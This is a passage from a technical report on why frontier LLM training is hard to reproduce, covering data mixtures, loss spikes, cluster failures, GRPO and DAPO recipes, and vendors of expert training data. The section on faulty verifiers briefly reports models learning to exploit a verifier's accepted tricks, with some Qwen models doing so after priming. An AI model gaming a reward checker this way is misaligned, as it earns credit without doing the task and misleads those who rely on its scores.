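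Small tests are still worth running. When Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of preparing data, the results for models of 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models of 6.9 billion. For models of 2.8 billion, the correlation was 0.98. However, those tests ended at 138 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the length of Microsoft's comparison. Microsoft now checks how candidate mixtures improve with scale, and in its final selection the same candidate remained best when the team used 2.8 times as much compute. Judging by active weights multiplied by tokens, each of the two large runs that taught Microsoft this lesson took over two-fifths as much compute as pretraining MAI-Thinking-1.

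### What the exact percentages would leave out

Microsoft published the final shares of seven broad families of text. Code makes up 54.6% of the pretraining mixture, STEM 15.8% and general web text 14.9%. In Olmo 3's mixture, web pages make up 76% and code about 7%. Both teams searched carefully for a good mixture, and the difference probably has a lot to do with their goals. When Microsoft combined its test results into a single score, coding counted for half of it and general knowledge for a tenth, so a competitor who copied the percentages would also copy those priorities.

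The competitor would also need the data. Microsoft's seven families cover hundreds of datasets, and the company withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". The percentages may not work on different text. Li and colleagues replaced a third of a web dataset with Wikipedia, books, code and other respected sources, in proportions that Meta had published for its first Llama model. This raised the score for three weaker web datasets by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. Whether the same proportions helped depended on how well the web text had already been filtered.

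A figure such as "20% high-quality web text" has no definite meaning without the classifier used to select that text. The Allen Institute released its classifiers. A group without a developer's classifiers can train its own, but those will select different pages, so the group may need a different mixture.

The tests used to choose the data may be the hardest thing to replace. Microsoft has nearly 40 private ones, built from sources such as its own unpublished code, conversations with its earlier models, and worked solutions commissioned from outside experts. It avoids relying on public tests partly because copies are all over the web. Data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general knowledge, apparently because it contained leaked test questions. The choice of tests also directly affects which data is chosen. When Ettinger and colleagues switched to tests that emphasised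 mathematics or coding, their method produced a different mixture.

Open projects have nevertheless come close to some models whose data is secret. Li and colleagues trained a model of 6.9 billion weights on public data. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model approached the scores of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Neither open model was trained on more than about 6 trillion tokens, though, and the ranking of Microsoft's two mixtures reversed only after roughly 10 trillion.

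## What goes wrong in a large training run that papers rarely describe?

In a large training run, a developer has to keep thousands of processors working on one job for weeks or months. Some problems are numerical, meaning that the machines work as designed but the loss jumps or the model stops improving as it should. The rest are operational, such as a broken chip or a fault in the program that supplies the text. Engineers often can't tell at first which kind they have, because a bad batch of text, a programming error and a faulty chip can all make the loss jump.

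### Unstable calculations

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, which may pass within a few steps or ruin the run. Software can catch most spikes. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on unstable training, compares each step's loss with the median of the previous 101 steps, though this test can miss a loss that stays high. After catching a spike, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the suspect text, or change settings such as the learning rate. They have to judge how far back to go, as the K2-Horizon engineers found.

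Developers would rather prevent spikes, and one well-understood cause is growth in the model's attention scores. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which decides how much every token should draw on the others. The head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token, and scores each pair of tokens i and j:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

An attention head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so a token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. If scores grow into the hundreds, nearly all the weight can fall on a single token, and a small change in the scores can alter the output abruptly.

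*Query-key normalisation* limits the scores by dividing each query and key by the root mean square of its entries before multiplying them. Each vector of d entries then has length √d, and no score can exceed √d. Microsoft AI used 128-entry vectors in MAI-Thinking-1, so the limit is about 11, although the model also learns scale factors that can raise it.

This remedy did not suit Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from Moonshot AI that is unrelated to K2-Horizon. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team, explains that the model stores its keys in compressed form when it runs, so the full keys are never available to normalise. The team also wanted to use Muon, an optimiser that makes training more effective per token than the usual choice, AdamW, but tends to produce larger scores. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the highest scores soon passed 1,000.

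The team's solution, MuonClip, adds a correction after each Muon update:

1. For each head, take the highest score S that it produced in the current batch.
2. If S is above a limit τ, which the team set at 100, compute γ = τ/S.
3. Multiply the weights that produce the head's queries by √γ, and do the same to those that produce its keys.

If a head's highest score is 400, for example, γ is 0.25 and the team halves both sets of weights, so the same text would then give a highest score of 100. The team corrects only the heads that exceed the limit, because it found that few do. All heads in Kimi K2 share one part of each key, so the team leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ. An engineer who missed this detail would disturb heads that were working properly.

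The Kimi Team reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its published loss curve is unsmoothed but omits the very beginning. The highest attention scores quickly rose to 100, stayed there for about 30% of the run and then fell without further adjustment. The team did not repeat the full-scale run without the correction that limits these scores, so it isn't certain that Kimi K2 would have failed without it. Other researchers are still looking for remedies. *Musec* and *EnergyCal*, which both address instability in Muon and related optimisers, appeared in September and October 2026.

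Mixture-of-experts models can also run into trouble when the router, a small component that chooses which experts process each token, sends too many tokens to the same few. Microsoft AI linked several early spikes in its run to such imbalance, mostly on program code. The team traced some of the imbalance at the start of training to the random initial weights, which made the attention layers average the tokens together, so the router received nearly identical inputs. In the team's illustration, the busiest expert received about four times its fair share of tokens, and setting the initial output of attention to zero reduced this to 1.6 times.

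Developers also add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Microsoft AI found that the penalty's formula mattered much less than whether the team measured expert use across the whole batch or separately on each processor. A report could easily name the formula and omit how the team measured use.

### The SmolLM3 restart

Some faults cause no spike. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, published in October 2025, describes one that wasted about a trillion tokens of training. The company planned to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs (the chips that do the training) for about a month. Tests on 100 billion tokens had gone well.

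Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The 24-terabyte dataset was on storage shared with other teams, and the system kept moving parts of it to slower disks. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own disks, but the slowdowns continued. They could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault, and the slowdowns got worse as the planned number of steps increased. The data loader, the program that supplies text to the model, was causing them by building an index that grew with the length of the run, so the short tests had not revealed the problem.

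The team switched to an older data loader, and the loss became noisier. This loader read each document's pieces in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the pieces and relaunched the run.

Training now ran smoothly for two days. At about a trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same point in training. SmolLM3 scored lower, although it had nearly twice as many weights and better data. Its loss was still falling, and nothing in the logs looked wrong.

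The team had already tested nearly every difference between the two projects. The main one left was *tensor parallelism*, which splits a model's large weight matrices across several GPUs. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-weight model using the SmolLM3 setup, with and without tensor parallelism, and the split version did consistently worse. They then found that the software gave both GPUs the same random seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights. The two halves of each split matrix therefore started with correlated values instead of independent ones.

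Within a day of noticing the gap, the team found the fault and fixed it by adding each GPU's index number to the seed. But it had to restart training from the beginning, which added roughly 18,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face thought that without the restart, SmolLM3 would probably have ended up about as good as SmolLM2 while using almost twice as much training compute.

The earlier tests had missed the fault because all the designs they compared used tensor parallelism and so shared it. The fault may also have affected the choice of optimizer. Muon had beaten AdamW in tests on models with 1 billion weights but became unstable more often with 3 billion, so the team chose AdamW. The team later suspected that the seed fault had caused the instability, but did not confirm this.

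An ordinary paper would probably have left all this out, because a technical report describes the run that produced the model, and the abandoned trillion tokens contributed nothing to that model. The fault was also outside what most people would call the method, since the data, architecture and learning rate were the same before and after the repair. The report could have given all of them correctly, and a reader whose software had the same fault would still have got a worse model. Hugging Face has put the repair in its public training software, so users of that software benefit even if they don't know about the fault. But finding the next such fault would require the same habit of comparing a new model with an older one, and saved checkpoints to make the comparison possible.

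Microsoft AI reports a much smoother run for MAI-Thinking-1. The loss recovered from every early spike, and the team did not skip any text or change the training settings partway through. But this was the fifth major generation of the design, and the team had made more than twenty changes to its software and infrastructure along the way. A final run can go smoothly in large part because engineers solved problems in earlier ones.

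### When the machines fail

The most complete figures on operational problems come from the Chinese company ByteDance. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months and describes ByteRobust, the company's system for handling them. The table combines this account with Hugging Face's experience with data loaders.

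| Trouble | How engineers notice it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed GPU or crashed program | An error message, usually within about a minute | Replace the machine and restart from a checkpoint |
| Hang, in which the job stops without an error | Training makes no progress; standard software may wait 30 to 60 minutes before it reports this | Compare what the processes were doing and remove the machines that stand out |
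| Slow machine | The whole job slows down | Check each machine's temperature and other readings |
| Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without an error | The loss jumps or becomes an invalid number | Repeat calculations with known answers on the suspect machines |
| Data-loader fault | Training slows down or the loss becomes noisy | Reproduce the problem on one machine, then replace or repair the loader |

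Errors in the GPU software layer made up 36% of incidents and hangs about 10%. Invalid loss values were only 0.3%, but ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to recover from one, compared with 93 seconds for a GPU software error. In one case of silent corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. Until a faulty machine is found, its wrong values can spread through the whole model, because the GPUs combine their results at every step.

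When ByteRobust detects a possible fault, it removes a whole group of machines rather than searching for the exact one. The group is typically eight machines, of which one or two are bad. Losing the six or seven good machines for a while wastes less GPU time than leaving nearly 10,000 GPUs idle during the search.

Microsoft AI makes corruption easier to spot by requiring exact repeatability, so that two runs with the same software, settings and machines produce bit-for-bit identical models. After a restart, the team repeats some steps and checks that the loss matches the earlier record. A mismatch is a sign of a fault. This requirement slows training because the GPUs must add numbers in a fixed order and the team has to turn off a faster way of combining results over the network.

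Engineers also interrupt runs deliberately to change code or data, which a table of final settings would not show. Such changes accounted for 17% of ByteDance's incidents, and they were part of the reason one job on 1,000 GPUs restarted 28 times in ten days. On two large models, they raised training speed during the run by factors of 1.25 and 1.58. They also introduced faults, and the ByteDance team had to return to an earlier version of the code 12 times on one model and 14 times on the other.

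### How often to save a checkpoint

A larger cluster fails more often because it has more parts. The training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and Wan and colleagues at ByteDance cite a failure about every 2.78 hours. That is one failure per 46,000 GPU-hours, within BLOOM's range of 32,000 to 65,000. The GPUs in the two runs were about equally reliable, but Meta used over forty times as many.

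Each failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss, but saving them also takes time. Suppose a save stops training for a time C, failures come every M on average, and engineers save at intervals of T. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the run. A failure wipes out half an interval on average, which adds T/(2M). The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

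The Young–Daly formula gives a best interval between checkpoints of about 18 minutes, if a save takes one minute and failures are as frequent as Llama 3's. Saving then takes 5.5% of the run and redoing lost work takes another 5.5%, not counting restart time.

The best way to reduce this loss is to shorten the pause in training at each save. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a standard method paused training for about 13 seconds, and ByteRobust paused it for 0.02 seconds. ByteRobust copies the model's state into ordinary memory while the GPUs keep working, and stores a backup on other machines. At Llama 3's failure rate, the formula gives an interval between saves of eight and a half minutes for the standard method and 20 seconds for ByteRobust. The combined loss falls from about 5% to 0.2%. In practice, ByteRobust can save after every training step while slowing the job by less than 1%.

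Reliability seems to have improved a lot. The 2024 survey describes a run that lost 56% of its time to failures. ByteDance reports up to 97% productive training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Microsoft AI reports 90% for MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 GPUs, with 51 hours lost, which implies a run of about three weeks. But 18 of those hours are for periods when training continued at reduced speed, which ByteDance's measure does not appear to count as lost time. Without them, Microsoft's figure would be about 93.5%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, not from an outside check.

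### How much of this is now public

The numerical remedies are the easiest to copy, because query-key normalisation and MuonClip each take a few lines of code and anyone can use them. Much of the basic training software is public too. Microsoft AI wrote its own from scratch, but says it drew on the open-source frameworks Megatron-Core, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan.

Operational knowledge is harder to get from publications. ByteDance's paper explains the design of ByteRobust, but the system has about 40,000 lines of code and depends on the company's internal scheduling software. Some of this knowledge also goes out of date with each generation of chips. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance found that diagnostic tools for new GPUs lag behind the hardware. Microsoft's engineers learned that a restarted job on the company's newest machines could crash repeatedly unless they first cleared the operating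 system's caches. The first companies to get new chips have to discover such problems themselves.

The most candid accounts come from small runs. SmolLM3 and BLOOM each used 384 GPUs, and BLOOM also has a public diary of its training. The K2-Horizon logs cover a much larger model. ByteDance, Microsoft and Meta have published statistics and designs from runs on roughly 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs, but much less about how engineers tracked down individual faults. None of these accounts covers a run on 100,000 GPUs, although the ByteDance team noted in 2025 that xAI had already built a cluster of that size.

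At documented scales, inexperience can roughly double the GPU-hours a run needs. A team that loses 56% of its time needs 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as one that loses 3%, and the SmolLM3 fault would have had a similar effect. A developer with plenty of chips could supply the extra hours. With 100,000 GPUs, a run would fail every 27 minutes at Llama 3's failure rate, or every 70 minutes at the lower rate of ByteDance's three-month job. A team that needed half an hour to restart would lose between a third and a half of its time to restarts alone.

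## Why do published reinforcement learning recipes often fail to reproduce?

DeepSeek described R1's learning algorithm in January 2025, and other groups soon tried to repeat its results. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such projects. One of them, TinyZero, trained a model with 3 billion weights for less than $30, and the model began to correct its own mistakes on arithmetic and logic puzzles. Matching DeepSeek's scores in competition mathematics proved much harder.

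For R1-Zero, a first version of R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, using simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. R1 itself also went through supervised fine-tuning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. Many companies have access to that much compute, so a shortage of chips can't fully explain why well-equipped groups fell short of the published results.

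### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes G answers, often 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer i a reward r_i, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes the answer's *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − m) / s, where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation.
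4. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the score an unfinished answer will get. GRPO doesn't need this model because it compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, for example, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. But if all 16 answers get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model has a probability p of answering correctly, the chance of this is

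p^G + (1 − p)^G

At 90% accuracy, about 18.5% of 16-answer groups provide no training signal, nearly all because every answer is right. At 95% accuracy, the share is 44%. As a model improves, it learns from a smaller share of each batch unless the developers change the questions.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, the software divides its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A token stops contributing to the update if this ratio rises above 1 + ε in a good answer or falls below 1 − ε in a bad one. This is called clipping, and ε is usually 0.2.

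### How DAPO closed the gap

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match DeepSeek's results. They complained that "key technical details" of the leading reasoning models were "concealed", citing OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 as examples. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had also used in one experiment. DeepSeek had reached 47% with it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, but the DAPO team reached only 30% with plain GRPO.

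The team stopped the model at 20,480 tokens, and its software initially penalised any answer that hit the limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving these answers out of the update raised the score from 30 to 36, the biggest early improvement.

The next change, which the team calls Clip-Higher, raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Under that limit, the model soon settled into nearly identical answers, so it had little chance to discover better ones. The higher limit lets the unlikely token reach 0.0128 in one batch, and over ten batches it can grow up to about twelvefold instead of sixfold. The score rose to 38.

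The team then added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and gradually reaches −1 at the limit. This brought the score to 41.

GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learned too little from good long answers and was corrected too little for rambling ones. Weighting tokens equally raised the score by only one point, to 42, though the team says it also made training more stable.

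The last change, dynamic sampling, discards any question that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, because the model learns nothing from it. The software then keeps trying new questions until the batch is full. With this change, the score rose from 42 to 50.

DAPO reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's model, though dynamic sampling means that each step requires more answers. The team released its code and its 17,000 training questions. DAPO's result shows that plain GRPO was missing something important, but DeepSeek may not have used the same remedies. DeepSeek also trained on different questions, which it has not released, and those may account for part of the gap. The measured contribution of each change also depends on the order in which the team added them, and it tested dynamic sampling only after adding all the others.

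Even a published formula can be interpreted in more than one way. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in all answers to one question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, describe this as an average over all tokens from all samples. Khatri and colleagues describe it as an average for each question, and treat averaging over the whole batch as a separate method. An engineer would have to check the code to be sure which average DAPO uses.

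### Do the same changes help other models?

Liu and colleagues tested popular changes one at a time in the same software. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, both as base models and after fine-tuning. Khatri and colleagues ran much longer tests, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. The results often differ from DAPO's:

| Change | DAPO, 32 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion weights | Longer runs, 8 billion weights |
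|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out answers that hit the length limit | +6 points | Clear benefit with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, little at 20,000 | Used a forced stop instead |
| Higher upper clipping limit | +2 points | Helped fine-tuned models; little benefit or some harm for base models | Other loss formulas did better |
| Weighting tokens equally | +1 point | Helped base models, but not fine-tuned ones | Averaging by question did best |
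| Removing questions with identical rewards | +8 points, with replacements | Not tested separately | Helped, without replacements |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | Used each group's | Best with the whole batch's | Made little difference |

DAPO started from a base model and had a limit of about 20,000 tokens. Based on Liu and colleagues' results, two of its changes should have helped little under those conditions, but together they added eight points. Neither result refutes the other, because the models differ in size and pretraining and the DAPO team measured each change on top of earlier ones. But a developer couldn't have predicted either study's results from the other's.

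The effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, depends on the data. If 15 of 16 answers are right, s is so small that the one wrong answer has an advantage of about −3.9. Liu and colleagues found that this can destabilise training on easy questions, where most groups have nearly all answers right. On hard questions, dividing by s made little difference. They got the best results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On base models, this and equal weighting of tokens were enough to beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe. They warn that their conclusions may not apply outside the Qwen family.

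Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed clipping altogether. They trained three models with between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights on 1,800 school mathematics problems. Without clipping, average scores on five English tests were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than with GRPO. These differences are too small to show that the simpler method is better. For the smallest model, one more correct answer on a 40-question test accounted for more than half of the 0.9-point gain. The study gives clearer evidence that models also need to learn from bad answers. When the team trained the smallest model only on answers with positive advantages, its average fell from 19.8 before training to 17.0.

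Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, consider the loss formula one of the most important choices. The two findings may be compatible, because clipping matters only when the model has changed since it wrote the answers. Khatri and colleagues let the model get up to eight updates ahead of the version that wrote them. Carrino and colleagues' simplified method trains on answers from the current model, so clipping has little effect.

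### Small tests and high ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their study, four times the figure for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. They wanted to know which recipes keep improving with more compute, and fitted this curve to each one:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of answers the model gets right on problems held back from training, R_0 is its starting value, and C is the compute used. A is the recipe's ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises.

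A recipe can look better in a short test and still have a lower ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at 0.2 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway from 0.2 to its ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first is ahead, at 0.35 versus 0.30. After 10,000, it is behind, at 0.47 versus 0.51. Khatri and colleagues saw this with larger batches and longer answers, which slowed early progress but led to better final results.

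The ScaleRL recipe combined the best choices, and its ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of the four published recipes it was compared with, including DAPO. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The problems were mainly mathematics, and the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

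The team then undid one choice at a time, with runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling as the full recipe, though usually more slowly. Some of the same choices had raised the ceiling considerably when the team added them to a simpler recipe, which suggests that good choices can partly substitute for each other. How much a competitor would gain from learning one withheld detail therefore depends on the rest of its recipe.

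### When two programs disagree about the same model

Developers usually run reinforcement learning with two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that calculates the weight updates. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. This is called training–inference mismatch.

The program that writes answers and the program that trains the model can calculate different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio used in clipping. Suppose the first program gives a rare token a probability of 0.0100 and the second gives it 0.0125. The ratio is 1.25, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so GRPO treats the token as if training had already made it much more likely, even though the model's weights haven't changed. If the answer was good, the model learns nothing from that token.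 Other tokens count too much or too little in the update. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers, so errors can build up until the run becomes unstable.

The Chinese developer MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the model's last layer, which produces the probabilities, so it used more precise 32-bit numbers for that layer in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues added this change to a simpler recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, matching the complete ScaleRL recipe. Removing it from the complete recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, but a larger mixture-of-experts model did better with it. As with SmolLM3's seed fault, a team could copy the published method correctly and still get a much worse result, here because of how its software rounds numbers.

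### Gains that shrink in a second test

Sometimes a recipe fails to reproduce because the original improvement was smaller than it looked. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed used in testing produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the tests they examined. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

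They recommend averaging at least ten test runs, but many published results used fewer. Each DAPO score is an average of 32 runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of 32 has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Test noise therefore can't explain the rise from 30 to 50 points, but it could explain the one-point gain from weighting tokens equally. Averaging test runs doesn't account for random variation in training, and measuring that would require training the model again.

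Several of the R1-inspired projects did poorly in the new tests. Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 for its three versions on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the original model, and found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, improved significantly, to 37.0, but this was below the 43.1 its developers had reported.

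Reinforcement learning on base models usually produced real gains, but these didn't always carry over to new questions. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 28.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7 for its base model, but on AIME 2025 it scored 8.8 compared with 8.7. Open Reasoner Zero held up better. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.7 on AIME 2024 and 15.7 on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same base model scored 12.3 and 7.3.

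Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by stronger models improved results more reliably. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5 and 26.0. This method is useful for developers who are catching up, but it requires a stronger model whose answers they can copy.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

Undisclosed pretraining data can also determine whether a recipe works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes the *Spurious Rewards* experiments of 2025, in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

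One explanation is that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, because it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, and random rewards may have strengthened this useful habit.

Another explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama, and adds that the Qwen model's score before training was probably too low because the prompt format didn't suit it. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from adapting to the format.

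*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the contamination explanation because the training data in its experiments doesn't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument depends on the list being complete, which outsiders can't check because they can't search the full pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, and it considers the question open.

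More recent experiments support the idea that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens, again with random rewards. The results differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, though neither version contained a problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

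This matters for the earlier studies because DAPO and *Tricks or Traps?* relied on Qwen, as did two of the three models in Carrino and colleagues' experiments. Comparisons between recipes on the same base model are still informative, since every recipe starts with the same advantage. But the winning recipe may help much less on a model with different pretraining data.

### When the verifier is wrong

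A verifier that makes few mistakes can still give many of its rewards to wrong answers if the questions are hard. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of them and 3% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it rewards the 50 right ones and about 28.5 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 36% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If half of the model's answers were right, only about 3% of the answers rewarded by the same verifier would be wrong.

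GRPO can amplify verifier errors. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a group of 16 and rejects the rest, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size. If the model never answers a question correctly, a verifier that accepts 3% of wrong answers will reward at least one in about 39% of groups. Dynamic sampling keeps those groups and discards the other 61%, in which the verifier made no mistake.

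The harm depends partly on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. Random errors mostly add noise, but if the verifier reliably accepts a particular trick, training can teach the model to use it. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model must first be able to produce the trick. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting the verifier even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. So a verifier that works well with one model may be unsafe with another.

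Developers reduce these errors by changing the questions as well as the verifier. The DAPO team used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. For a problem whose answer is 11 − 2√6, the new question gives the answer's form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A simple program can check this reliably, though a wrong answer such as 10 − 3√6 would also give 19. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions, because a model can get them right with bad reasoning.

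Ji and colleagues checked mathematics answers with a public tool from Hugging Face and ran code against test cases, with partial credit for each test passed. They discarded any problem that R1 never solved, since it might be too hard or the verifier might be unable to recognise a correct answer. They found that their small model learned best from problems it could already solve some of the time. A list of training questions is therefore less useful to a team with a stronger or weaker model, because that team would need to select its own.

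Developers' reports vary widely in how much they say about rewards and environments. Microsoft describes its own at length, while the report on Inkling gives little more than a count of attempts. Companies also buy environments from outside suppliers. If another team has the verifier's code and the questions, it can measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers from the team's own model. If it has only a description, it has to build its own verifier, which may make different mistakes.

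## What do developers buy from expert data vendors?

A developer that lacks good questions or a reliable verifier can pay another company to make them. Expert data vendors hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to produce training material. The best-known vendors are American and include Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor and Turing.

The simplest product is a demonstration, an expert's own answer to a question, which developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Vendors also sell preference judgements, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature from December 2025, calls this a crude signal, and the choice alone doesn't record why one answer was better. Other products include hard problems with checked answers, which suit subjects where a program can mark the result. For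 questions with no single right answer, vendors sell rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet.

RL environments are the most elaborate product. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation from November 2026, gives the example of a vendor that builds a working copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for good slides. For programming, vendors buy companies' code repositories, which contain bugs and engineers' fixes. The model gets the code as it was before a fix and has to repair the bug.

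Building one of these tasks can take a lot of work. For a fault-finding test that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also prepares chat records, monitoring tools, a place to run the software and a reference repair.

### How a legal task becomes a reward

Suppose a developer notices that its model keeps making mistakes with one kind of contract, and hires Mercor to help fix this. *揭秘Mercor*, a profile of the company by the Chinese journalist 周 (2026), reports that the developer's own researchers usually set the training goals and data standards, while Mercor finds the experts, checks their qualifications and manages production.

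In one advert, Mercor sought a bilingual legal expert with an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. It offered $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over about two months. Applicants had to submit a CV, sit two interviews with an AI system and complete a paid trial. The work involved translating and checking Chinese legal material, but a vendor could recruit people to write contract tasks in much the same way.

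On some projects, Mercor's contractors use software called RL Studio, which gives each of them the role of writer or reviewer. The writer sets the question, attaches any files the model will need, such as a contract, and writes the rubric. The reviewer approves the task or sends it back with comments. The developer then has to check that the task is the right difficulty for its own model.

During training, another model usually does the marking, since no lawyer could read millions of attempts. A simple way to turn its verdicts into a reward is

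R = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k

Here c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is that criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric gives four points for noticing that a clause leaves the client with unlimited liability, three for citing the right law, two for supporting the conclusion with evidence and one for a clear recommendation. An answer that misses only the clause earns 0.6, and one that lacks only the recommendation earns 0.9. Partial credit also makes it less likely that every attempt in a group earns the same reward, so the model can learn from a question it never answers perfectly.

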